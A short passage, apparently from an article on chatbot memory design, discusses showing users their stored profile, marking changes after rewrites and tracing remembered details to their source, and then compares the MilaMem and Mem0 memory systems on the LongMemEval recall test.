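If the profile is stored as text, however, the product can show all of it rather than just the highlights, even without separate entries. The product could also mark what changed after each rewrite, so that users don't have to reread the whole profile. Xu and colleagues add that users should be able to see where a remembered detail came from and what they would have to change to stop it from affecting later replies. For the sentence about leaving the company, the product could link to the ten chats and let the user keep the subject out of future rewrites.

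Chatbots may not need to rewrite users' messages to recall them well. MilaMem keeps each message as the user wrote it and marks it as current, replaced or removed. On LongMemEval, a test of recall across many conversations, it answered 73% of the questions correctly, while Mem0, which rewrites conversations into short facts, answered 71%. The gap is too small to show that MilaMem is better, but it suggests that a company can keep memories in a form users can trace without making recall noticeably worse.
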